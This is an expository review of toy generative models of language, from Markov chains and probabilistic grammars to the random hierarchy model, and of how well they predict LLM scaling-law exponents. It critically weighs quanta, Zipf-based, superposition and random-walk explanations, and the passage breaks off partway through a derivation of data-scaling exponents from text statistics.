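# Toy generative models of language and their record of predicting real LLM behaviour

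## Toy models of language and what they are built to explain

A toy model of language is a small artificial source of text whose rules its builder knows completely. It might be a grammar with five rules, or a list of invented people and birthplaces. Researchers train neural networks on such text, or work out mathematically what a network could learn from it, hoping to explain large language models (LLMs). The term also covers models that simplify the network instead of the text.

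An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, an algorithm runs through a huge body of text and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to raise the probability of whichever token came next. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. For example, a model that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of log 4, or about 1.39, on that token. Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, to turn it into an assistant.

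Nearly all LLMs are transformers, and attention is the part of a transformer that matters most for toy models. Each position in the text has a vector, which is a list of numbers. At each position, an attention head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones. It then transforms the vectors at those positions, takes their weighted average, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The weights depend on the tokens, so a head can use information from the previous word in one sentence and from forty words back in another. A transformer stacks many layers of these heads, alternating with layers that process each position separately.

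To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. At a sampling temperature T, the program first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. When T is 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. When T is above 1, the probabilities become more even.

### Why researchers invent text

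Nobody knows the true probability that "sleep" follows "dogs near cats" in English, so nobody can say how much of an LLM's remaining loss is the model's error and how much is irreducible because text is partly unpredictable. For artificial text, both the true probabilities and this split can be calculated. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, compute exact next-token probabilities for a grammar that produces texts of 1,024 tokens. They sample from those probabilities without using a neural network, so their results must come from the grammar and the sampling.

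The other big reason to use artificial languages is control. Natural languages differ in many ways at once, so comparing how well models learn English and Japanese reveals little about the effect of any single property. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026) makes this argument and distinguishes two ways to create an artificial language. A researcher can alter a real corpus by rule, which preserves the richness of real text but also many properties the researcher didn't choose, and adds any errors the rule introduces. Or the researcher can write a grammar from scratch, which gives more control but less realism.

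*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) adds a practical argument for toy models. When academic groups pretrain models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the random starting weights and the order of the data can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, while the reported gains from a new architecture are often about 2%. Models of that size also do no better than guessing on the simplest two-step inferences, so the comparison cannot show which architecture reasons better. Small models trained on a task that isolates one skill do show clear differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu compares this approach to the frictionless planes of physics.

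That comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists can add friction back in, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a toy grammar leaves out. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also defend solvable toys by analogy with physics, and they give an example of one that misleads. Replacing a network with its linear approximation around its starting parameters makes training exactly solvable. But the approximation cannot learn new internal features as real networks do, so it often overestimates how much data a network needs.

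### The families of toy

The simplest toy model of language is the Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current one. If there are two tokens, A and B, and each new token repeats the last with probability 0.85, the output is long runs of As and Bs. In an n-gram model, the next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens. In practice, the model's probabilities come from counting how often each sequence of n tokens occurs in a corpus.

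In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the chain runs over unseen states, and each state emits a token. For example, one state might emit "rain" or "sun" and another "goal" or "match", with the source switching state only occasionally. A reader sees the words and has to infer the state. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) generate whole documents this way in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They first draw a hidden concept for each document, and the concept fixes the transition probabilities of the HMM that writes it.

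A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) generates a sentence by growing a tree. It has hidden symbols, visible tokens, and rules that replace a hidden symbol by a string of symbols, each with a probability. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the symbol itself, whatever stands around it. Here is one with five rules:

- S → N V, with probability 1
- N → N near N, with probability 0.2
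- N → dogs, with probability 0.5
- N → cats, with probability 0.3
- V → sleep, with probability 1

Generation starts from S and always expands the leftmost hidden symbol. One possible run is S → N V → N near N V → dogs near N V → dogs near cats V → dogs near cats sleep. Multiplying the probabilities of the rules gives this sentence a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. The next-token probabilities are also exact. After an opening "dogs", the next word is "sleep" with probability 0.8 and "near" with probability 0.2, so the lowest average loss a model of any size can reach at that point, the irreducible loss, is 0.50.

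The random hierarchy model (RHM) is a PCFG with a fully regular structure. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) defines it as a tree of fixed depth L in which every hidden symbol splits into s symbols, using one of m equally likely rules, and each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. The rules are random but fixed, and no two symbols share an expansion, so the visible tokens determine the whole tree above them. The paper's running example has L = 3, s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8, so every sentence has 2³ = 8 tokens. There are 32 choices for the root and 8 at each of the seven branchings, which makes about 67 million sentences, or one in every 16,384 possible strings. This regularity makes it possible to calculate how much text a network needs to learn each level.

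The random language model (RLM) goes the other way and asks what a typical grammar looks like. DeGiuli (2018), in *Random Language Model*, considers every possible rule that turns one hidden symbol into two. With 40 hidden symbols there are 64,000 such rules, and each gets a random weight. A "grammar temperature" sets how widely the weights spread. When it is high, the weights are nearly equal and the sentences look like noise; when it is low, a few rules dominate and structure appears. (DeGiuli reported a sharp transition between the two, which others dispute.)

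Spin models come from the physics of magnets. They contain many units that each take one of several states. Pairs of units interact, and arrangements with lower energy are more probable. Suppose a text has two tokens, each either A or B, and its energy is −1 if they match and 0 if they differ. At a physical temperature of 1, AA and BB each have a probability of about 0.37, and AB and BA each have a probability of about 0.13. In *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) sampled 3,000 artificial sentences of 20 tokens from a Potts model, a larger model of this kind whose units can take more than two states. They proved that, with enough data, a single attention layer can learn the interactions exactly if it is simplified so that its weights depend only on position. An ordinary single layer fell short of the optimum.

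Other physicists apply the spin picture to the network itself. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) treat the vectors inside a transformer as spins and attention as the force between them. *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025) expressed attention as a two-spin interaction and gave the example of a prompt that triggers endless repetition of one word.

The last family, collections of made-up facts, is simpler. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses invented people such as James Frida Zhu, a native of Shanghai with a degree in statistics who lives in Cairo. Each person has six attributes, and a program writes biographies by filling in sentence templates. No fact follows from any other, so a model can only get one right by having stored it. A model that knows how common each birthplace is, but nothing about individuals,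 has a loss equal to the entropy of the birthplace distribution. This gives an exact baseline, and a lower loss shows that the model knows something about particular people. The format comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which used 100,000 people with random, independent attributes. The companion instalment on knowledge manipulation (2023) relies on these biographies for its negative results, because the experimenter controls the order in which the facts appear.

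### Why a tree connects distant words

Grammars that generate trees are appealing largely because they can reproduce a statistical property of real text. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured how much information one character carries about another in samples of Wikipedia, French text and English articles. The information fell with distance roughly as a power law, far more slowly than it would in a Markov chain. They also showed how a tree produces such a law.

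In the earlier chain, which repeats its last token with probability 0.85, the correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 if A counts as +1 and B as −1. Each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.7, so tokens r apart have a correlation of 0.7^r, which decays exponentially with distance.

Now grow a tree in which every symbol has two children and each child copies its parent with probability 0.85. The correlation still shrinks by a factor q = 0.7 per branch, but there are far fewer branches to cross. A subtree of height h covers s^h tokens, so two tokens r apart typically share an ancestor about log_s(r) levels up. The path from one to the other, up and back down, has about 2 log_s(r) branches. The correlation is therefore about

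q^(2 log_s r) = r^(2 log_s q),

which is a power of r. With s = 2 and q = 0.7 the power is 2 × log 0.7 / log 2, or about −1.03. Doubling the distance adds only two branches and so multiplies the correlation by 0.49, whether the doubling is from 4 to 8 or from 4,000 to 8,000.

| Distance r | Branches in the tree | Correlation, tree | Correlation, chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.058 |
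| 64 | 12 | 0.014 | 0.0000000001 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 0.0008 | about 10^−159 |

(Mutual information, the statistic that Lin and Tegmark used, goes as the square of a small correlation, so its power here would be about −2.06. In the RHM the correlation falls with a power of −log m / log s, which is −3 for the example above.)

Lin and Tegmark proved that mutual information also decays exponentially in a hidden Markov model, unless the model is periodic or has states that it can never leave or never reach, in which case the information can level off at a constant. A Markov chain with a longer memory could in principle capture longer-range dependence, but a chain over four symbols that conditions on the previous 1,000 symbols needs more than 10^602 parameters.

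The derivation is mathematically correct, but *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) found that its assumptions fail on parse trees, the grammatical diagrams of real sentences. The paper mainly used about a million sentences from the Wall Street Journal, with further tests on Wikipedia text and a Japanese collection. The derivation requires correlation to fall exponentially with distance in the tree, but the measured correlation fell as a power law. It also requires balanced trees, in which distance along the sentence grows exponentially with distance in the tree. In the newspaper text, distance along the sentence grew as the 0.72 power of tree distance, more slowly than a straight line, because English sentences branch heavily to one side. The context-free assumption also failed, since the expansions of two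 phrases stayed correlated even when the types of both phrases were held fixed.

So trees within sentences probably do not explain the power law through Lin and Tegmark's mechanism. Trees of paragraphs and sections still might, but the annotated collections are too small to settle this. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that a network's ability to learn PCFGs will not explain its ability to learn the syntax of real languages.

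Two other regularities of text are often cited as evidence for a toy model and are easy to confuse with this one. Zipf's law says that a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, with the second most common word appearing about half as often as the first. Heaps' law says that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below one, so new words keep appearing but ever more rarely. Neither law requires long-range structure. Shuffling the words of a novel removes the correlations between distant words but leaves word frequencies unchanged, so reproducing Zipf's law is fairly weak evidence for a toy model.

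### The behaviour in need of explanation

Researchers have used these toys to explain six things that LLMs do.

- Scaling laws: the loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as developers add data, parameters or computing power.
- In-context learning: a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its parameters, as when GPT-3 reads that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian and then completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".
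- Repetition at low temperature: when the sampling temperature is low, the output often falls into a loop of the same words.
- Hallucination: a model states false things fluently and with confidence, for instance about a person who never appeared in its training text.
- Failed reversal of facts: a model that has learned to give a person's birthplace from the name often cannot give the name from the birthplace and other details.
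- Shallow fine-tuning: further training can change how a model responds while leaving most of what it learned in pretraining in place, so that the old behaviour may come back.

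## Stating a prediction so that it can fail

Of those six behaviours, scaling laws have the best measurements and the most explanations. At least half a dozen toys produce a loss that falls as a power law, and they do it for different reasons, some of which exclude each other. Reproducing the curve is therefore a very easy test to pass. Seven questions make it harder:

1. Does the toy itself show the effect? Derivations involve approximations, and a simulation of the same toy sometimes behaves differently.
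2. Did the researchers measure the toy's inputs on real text, or adjust them until the output matched? An adjusted input uses up the evidence.
3. Do rival toys predict something different? If they all predict the same thing, a success supports them all equally.
4. Did the researchers fix the prediction before the test, and then try it on new cases?
5. Do real models contain the mechanism that produces the effect in the toy?
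6. If someone changes a real model in the way the toy recommends, does the predicted effect follow?
7. What range of model sizes does the evidence cover? A pattern that holds from ten million to a billion parameters can still break at a hundred billion.

Timing separates a prediction from a postdiction, which explains a result that is already known. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published power laws for the loss of language models in 2020, so any later toy model that yields a power law is a postdiction. The match can still be good evidence if the toy could hardly have given a different result, but it is poor evidence if the author could have tried several assumptions and kept the one that worked. Readers usually can't tell whether that happened.

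Predicting a number is also a stricter test of a toy than predicting only the shape of a curve. Far fewer toys will match "the loss falls as the 0.35 power of the number of parameters" by luck than will match "the loss falls as a power law", because quite a few smooth falling curves look like power laws over the range of sizes that researchers can afford to train.

We can apply these questions to the popular claim that the loss follows a power law because text contains many power laws, the best known of which is Zipf's law.

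### Skills learned in order of frequency

The most developed version of the claim comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a way of adding numbers, or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A model either has it or doesn't. In the simplest version each token depends on one quantum, and the k-th most common quantum matters for a fraction of tokens

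p_k ∝ k^−(1+a), with a > 0.

The model learns the quanta in order of frequency. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that depends on it. After n quanta, the excess loss (the part above the irreducible loss) is proportional to the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ constant × ∫ k^−(1+a) dk, from n to infinity, which is proportional to n^−a.

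If a = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta multiplies the excess loss by 2^−0.4, or about 0.76, whether the increase is from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The model learns each skill suddenly, but the average loss over thousands of skills falls smoothly.

Two more assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−a). If the model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the rarest quantum it learns from D tokens is the one for which D × p_n equals that number. So n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The data exponent should therefore equal the size exponent divided by one plus the size exponent. This relation is the most testable part of the account because it has no adjustable numbers.

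Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one a small network reads a string of 100 bits and has to determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks come up much more often than others, with a = 0.4. As predicted, the average loss fell as a power law, and the network learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. But even on this purpose-built task, one of the theory's main numbers was too low. The theory gives an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, and the measured exponent was about 0.45, because the network learned rare subtasks faster than the theory assumes.

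"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its prediction on Pythia, a family of open models all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Among the six smallest models, loss fell as size to the power −0.083. The paper left out the seventh and largest model, which did not fit the line. That exponent implies that the frequencies of quanta, or skills, should fall as rank to the power −1.083. Nobody has a list of an LLM's skills, so the paper took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped them by gradient, the direction in which each token would push the model's parameters. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell as rank to the power of about −1.24.

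They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and call the result very roughly compatible. I would rate the agreement lower, because in their appendix the same method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4. Scaling also depends on the slope's distance from −1, so slopes of −1.08 and −1.24 correspond to exponents of 0.08 and 0.24, a threefold difference.

 The gradient method is too blunt to tell those apart.

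The expected sudden jumps are also scarce in real models. The loss on a few tokens drops once, at a particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improves at several sizes. The quanta account can accommodate this if we assume that most tokens depend on many quanta at once. Michaud and colleagues concede it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth.

### How a missing constant shrinks an exponent

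The figure of 0.083 also has a problem that affects many published exponents. Michaud and colleagues fitted a pure power law to the total loss, but only the excess above the irreducible loss should follow one. Suppose the irreducible loss is 2, and the excess is 1 for some small model and halves with every tenfold increase in size. The true exponent is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. The total loss for the first three models is 3, 2.5 and 2.25. A straight line on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.08 between the first two models and 0.05 between the second and third. The fitted exponent is several times too small and depends on which models are included in the fit.

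Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same Pythia losses with a constant for the irreducible loss. The exponent nearly doubled, and the mean squared error of the fit fell by almost a factor of ten. An exponent of about 0.15 would move the expected slope for the groups of tokens from −1.08 to about −1.15. The measured slope of −1.24 is compatible with both values, so the grouping test would have passed with either target.

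### Starting from word frequencies instead

Nobody can count skills directly, but anyone can count words. Several toys start there, and their inputs are easier to check.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) illustrates the argument with an artificial source called a Santa Fe process. Each token pairs a topic number k, drawn with probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)), with a yes-or-no fact about topic k. A single coin flip settles each fact permanently, so the fact is unpredictable the first time it appears and perfectly predictable afterwards. The number of different topics in t tokens grows as t^(1/(1+a)), which is Heaps' law. The excess loss is proportional to the rate at which new topics appear, which falls as t^(−a/(1+a)), the same exponent as in the quanta account.

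Here the input can come from real text. Other researchers had used compression software on corpora of about a billion tokens to estimate how total unpredictability grows with text length, and found an exponent of about 0.8. If this equals 1/(1+a), then a is 0.25, and the scaling exponents should be 0.20 for data and 0.25 for model size. Dębowski compares these with the 0.095 and 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, and notes that the corpora differed greatly in size. Fits that include the irreducible loss give very different exponents, about 0.37 for data and 0.35 for size in the case of Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to find the best balance of size and data. The predictions are therefore too high for Kaplan's measurements and too low for Chinchilla's. This is still a better test than fitting a, because the predictions could fail.

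Bigram models run into a different difficulty. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a model that is just a table of scores, with one row for each current token and one column for each next token. Training adjusts each row at a speed proportional to the frequency of its token. When token frequencies fall faster than 1/k, so that a is above zero, the error falls with training steps to the power a/(1+a), as before. But Zipf's law puts a at about zero for real text. In that case, for a vocabulary of d tokens, the remaining share of the error after t steps is roughly

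1 − log t / log d.

The predicted error falls with the logarithm of the number of training steps. With 32,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, halving the error takes about 180 steps and reducing it to a tenth takes about 11,000. The formula came close to the actual training curve for bigrams from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, limited the size of the table instead of the training time. Their model must describe each token with N random numbers, where N stands for the width of a network. When a is above zero, the error due to limited width falls as N^−a. When a is zero, it follows the same logarithm, with N in place of t. When a is below zero, it hardly falls until N is comparable to the vocabulary size. They measured frequency exponents of 0.935 in WikiText-2, a small Wikipedia corpus,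 and 0.944 in OpenWebText2, so a is slightly negative in both. Their curves very closely match bigram models fitted to these corpora, but they did not compare the curves with transformers.

When a toy model's frequencies come from real word counts, the clean power law tends to disappear. The quanta account avoids this only because it uses the frequencies of skills that nobody has counted.

Zipf's law can also hold in a toy grammar without setting the exponent of the loss curve. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the rules at one level of the random hierarchy model power-law frequencies instead of equal ones. When a network had to name the root symbol of a sentence, its error eventually fell as a power law with exponent a/(1+a), where a comes from the distribution of rule frequencies.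 When it had to predict the next token, as LLMs do, the shape of the tree set the exponent of the loss, and the rule frequencies affected only the finer details of the curve.

### Too many features for the available width

In the models discussed here, a transformer's vectors have at most a few thousand entries, while the vocabulary alone can exceed fifty thousand tokens. The directions that represent different things therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a toy network that compresses many features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them. They controlled the overlap with weight decay, a training term that shrinks parameters towards zero.

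With little overlap, the network stores the most common features and drops the rest. The loss is the total frequency of the dropped features, which is the quanta sum once more and falls as m^−a. With strong overlap, every feature gets a vector and the loss comes from interference between them. The interference between two features depends on the square of the dot product of their vectors, and for many vectors spread evenly through m dimensions this is about 1/m. The loss then falls as 1/m, whether the feature frequencies follow a power law, an exponential or a straight line. (Very steep power laws, with a above about 0.5, make it fall faster.)

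This toy model predicts that loss falls with width m to the power 1. Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. With a constant included in the fit, they found a power of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the prediction but slightly below it. They also checked the mechanism and found that the squared overlaps between token vectors in the models' output layers fell roughly as 1/m, as the toy model predicts. This is weaker support than it sounds, because vectors pointing in random directions also have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m.

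Depth is also a confounder, because the wider models in these families are usually deeper. Liu and colleagues expect depth to become the main limit above 70 billion parameters, where developers have tended to add layers. They also suggest that training methods that encourage superposition would improve small models. They base this on their interpretation of nGPT, an existing architecture that keeps its vectors at a fixed length and trains faster. Nobody designed nGPT to test the toy model, so the question about changing a real model remains open.

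### A power law from data without one

Barkeshli and colleagues tested the claim more directly by removing the power laws from the data. They built an Erdős–Rényi graph, which links each pair of nodes with the same small probability. It had 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, or about 13 neighbours per node. Each "text" was a random walk on this graph, where each token was a node and the next token was chosen with equal probability from that node's neighbours. No node was vastly more common than the others, and correlations along the walk decayed exponentially.

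The experiments used two-layer transformers of different widths trained on walks of 50 tokens. Each setting's result is the best from 14 learning rates and three random starts. The excess loss still followed power laws, scaling as the number of parameters to the power −1.03 on average, and as the amount of data to the power −0.75. Power laws fit better than exponential curves, with a mean squared error about 7 times lower for parameters and 24 times lower for data. But beating an exponential is a weak test, and it doesn't rule out other slowly falling curves.

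On a smaller graph, with about 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges, the two exponents were 0.67 and 0.68. A graph with power-law connections gave results much like those from the graph without them, though the fit for parameters was slightly worse.

Ordinary statistics explains why some power law should appear for data. A program could learn the walk by counting how often each step occurs. The error in each estimated probability shrinks as 1/√D, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of that error, so the loss falls as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. This requires nothing special in the data. The transformers improved more slowly than the counting program would, and Barkeshli and colleagues do not derive the exponent of 0.75.

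They then trained a new two-layer transformer on each of four kinds of text, each closer to real language than the last. The first was generated by a bigram model of FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of educational web pages. The second and third were generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on that corpus, and the fourth was the corpus itself.

| Training text | Estimated irreducible loss | Exponent, parameters | Exponent, data | Power-law error lower than exponential by (parameters, data) |
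| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | not given | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7×, 24× |
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56×, 390× |
| Output of one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 22×, 60× |
| Output of two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 11×, 24× |
| Real text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 15×, 15× |

The exponent for parameters halves from bigram text to real text, and almost all of the drop happens in the first step. The exponent for data changes much less. Bigram text also gives a cleaner power law than real text, so a clean power law isn't evidence that a model is learning rich structure.

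These results have limits, several of which Barkeshli and colleagues point out. The fitted exponents depend on which part of the curve is fitted. The random-walk results needed a careful search for good learning rates. Small models may do badly because they are hard to train, not because they lack capacity. If so, a better training algorithm could change or even eliminate the scaling law for parameters. Power laws might also develop in the network's internal activity even though the data have none, in which case a modified version of the original claim could still be true.

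Even so, the experiment shows that loss can follow a power law without power laws in the data, so the shape of the loss curve alone cannot show that they caused it. Text does contain power laws, and they may still drive the loss of LLMs even if something else drives it for random walks. The shape can only rule out toy models that produce a different one, such as the ordinary random hierarchy model when the task is to name the root symbol, where the error stays high and then drops in an S-shaped curve.

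Other toy models derive the same power-law shape from different assumptions. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) models learning as crossing barriers. If the barrier heights are exponentially distributed, the waiting times follow a power law, even though the model doesn't assume one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation, the physics of how randomly connected clusters form. It obtains either clusters that behave like quanta or a smooth low-dimensional surface that a network has to approximate, and both cases lead to power-law loss.

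### Telling toys apart by their exponents

Exponents might still distinguish between models whose curves have the same shape. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) makes a claim about them that is unusually open to refutation, which is that the exponents are the same whatever the text and the data affect only the coefficients. The paper derives a loss that falls as training time to the power −1/3 from the way a network turns scores into sharply peaked probabilities. Superposition adds a term proportional to 1/width, and the averaging of errors across layers adds one proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth, so if width and depth grow together, the loss falls as N^−1/3.

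| Toy | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data or training steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quanta; Santa Fe process | a | a/(1+a) |
| Bigram models, a above zero | a (width) | a/(1+a) |
| Bigram models, a = 0, as in real text | logarithm, no exponent | logarithm, no exponent |
| Strong superposition | 1 (width) | not derived |
| Random hierarchy model with power-law rules, next token | not derived | set by the tree |
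| Fixed exponents | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first two rows show that measuring these exponents cannot distinguish quanta from Santa Fe facts. But data can contradict the relation between their two columns, and a refit of the Chinchilla data does. A size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.35/1.35, or 0.26, but the refitted value is 0.37. Michaud and colleagues had compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the quanta account. The Chinchilla figure is also uncertain, since the original analysis of the same experiments gave 0.28, which is close to the predicted 0.26.

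Both values are reasonably close to 1/3, as Liu and Gore point out. Their formula fits Pythia, Chinchilla and a third family, Farseer, well with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values. It also implies that loss should vary inversely with compute raised to the power 1/6, or 0.167, when compute is split optimally between model size and data. Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.16 from the Chinchilla data by a different method. All of these results explain data that already existed, and Liu and Gore left out runs with too little training, to which they say the formula does not apply.

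A sharper test keeps the network the same and changes the text. If Liu and Gore are right, only the coefficients should change. In the experiments with simplified language, the parameter exponent changed from 0.98 to 0.50, which at face value counts against them. This result isn't decisive, because those networks had only two layers and the formula is meant for large, well-trained models with sharply peaked predictions. Training choices can also change exponents. On the same real corpus, Barkeshli and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 0.35 in one set-up and 0.50 in another. The set-ups differed in context length, batch size and how the learning rate scales with width.

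Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the exponent for data depends on the text, contrary to Liu and Gore. They argue that two measurable properties of a corpus are enough to calculate it, with no adjustable parameters.

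## Predicting how fast loss falls with more text

The calculation came from the random hierarchy model (RHM), a toy grammar with L levels, in which each hidden symbol has s branches and m rules. Physicists first worked out how much data a network needs to learn the grammar. They then applied part of the argument to real text, and by 2026 they had dropped the grammar.

### How correlations reveal hidden symbols

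Suppose a hidden symbol can become either "big dog" or "large hound". In the RHM, the rest of the sentence depends on the hidden symbol and not on which pair it becomes, so both pairs have the same correlations with everything outside them. A network that detects this can treat the pairs as synonyms and replace each with the same single symbol. That shortens the sentence from s^L symbols to s^(L−1), and doing it L times leaves only the root symbol.

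Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, tested whether networks learn this way. Their networks saw a whole sentence and had to name its root. With n_c possible roots, deep networks needed about

P* = n_c × m^L

training sentences to bring their error below a tenth of what guessing would give. For the earlier example (L = 3, s = 2, m = 8, v = 32), which has 32 roots, P* is 32 × 8³ = 16,384 of the 67 million possible sentences. Two-layer networks did far worse. They had to see a sizeable share of all possible sentences, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with sentence length. Deep networks also failed when the researchers set up training so that the networks could not form new internal features.

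The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. With v roots, the correlation between a group of s tokens and the root has variance 1/(v³m^(L+1)) across random grammars. Estimating that correlation from P sentences gives an error with variance 1/(v²mP). The two variances are equal when P = v × m^L. With fewer sentences, noise hides the resemblance between synonyms.

Cagnetta and colleagues also swapped groups of tokens for synonyms and measured how much the activity of the networks' second layer changed. For every grammar they tried, the change shrank towards zero as the training set passed P*. For a simplified network, they proved that the network starts to become insensitive to such swaps at the training-set size where the correlations become detectable.

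An LLM has no root labels to learn from, only the next token. Cagnetta and Wyart therefore looked at correlations with the last token of the sentence instead. These weaken in steps, because what matters is how far up the tree two tokens share an ancestor. If the ancestor is ℓ levels up, the typical correlation is

√[(1 − f) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))], where f = m/v^(s−1).

Here f is the fraction of all possible groups of s symbols that the grammar allows. The sampling noise is 1/√(v²P). Setting the two equal gives the number of sentences needed to use ℓ levels of the tree:

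P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − f).

Each extra level multiplies the requirement by m², because the path between the two tokens gains two branches, each with a choice of m rules. In the example f is 1/4, and the theory gives these values:

| Levels in use | Earlier tokens in use | Training sentences needed | Average number of possible last tokens | Upper bound on loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none | 32 | 3.47 |
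| 1 | 1 | 341 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 21,845 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Three-layer transformers trained on this grammar improved in steps, at roughly these training-set sizes. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the step that matched the remaining tokens. They also tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input, by either replacing a hidden symbol or keeping it and redrawing the tokens beneath it. Once the training set exceeded P_ℓ, the internal representation of a level-ℓ symbol changed when the symbol was replaced but hardly changed when the tokens were redrawn. The toy model therefore shows the effect its theory describes, although nobody had proved that gradient-based training must follow these correlations.

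Each new level multiplies the required data by m² and, once several levels are in use, multiplies the excess loss by about f. The excess loss therefore falls as a power law in the amount of data, with exponent log(1/f) / (2 log m). In the example, 64 times the data cuts the excess loss to a quarter, so the exponent is 1/3.

This also explains why power-law rule frequencies did not change the exponent in the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues. Rare rules take more data to learn, which spreads out each step, but the factor of m² between one level and the next stays the same.

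### Usable context grows with the training set

Written in terms of distance instead of levels, the RHM's correlations fall roughly as t^−β for tokens t apart, with β = log m / log s. Noise falls as P^−1/2. The farthest token that a network can use is therefore at a distance of about

t* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

In the example β is 3, so doubling the usable context takes 64 times the data.

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the same relation holds for real text, and tested it on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on Wikipedia articles. They treated each character as a token, and each collection had a little over a million characters. In Shakespeare, correlations between characters fell with an exponent of β ≈ 1.4, so the usable context should grow as P^(1/2.8), or about 2.3 times for ten times the text.

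To check this, they trained small transformers on contexts of different lengths. A model limited to t characters of context should stop improving once it has trained on enough text to use all t. The amount of text needed should grow as t^2.8, or about sevenfold for each doubling of t. If that is right, the loss curves should line up when rescaled by this power, and they did for both Shakespeare and Wikipedia.

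This was a prediction about real text, made from a quantity that can be measured by counting characters, but it covered only the point where each curve flattens. The slope before that point was a measured input to the analysis.

### An exponent from two measurements

Predicting the slope as well requires knowing how much a longer context lowers the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues added this to the theory in 2026 with a four-step argument.

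1. Choose a distance n. For every pair of tokens, count how often they occur n apart, and subtract how often they would do so if they were independent. This gives a large table of differences. Its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in the table, and in real text it falls roughly as n^−β.
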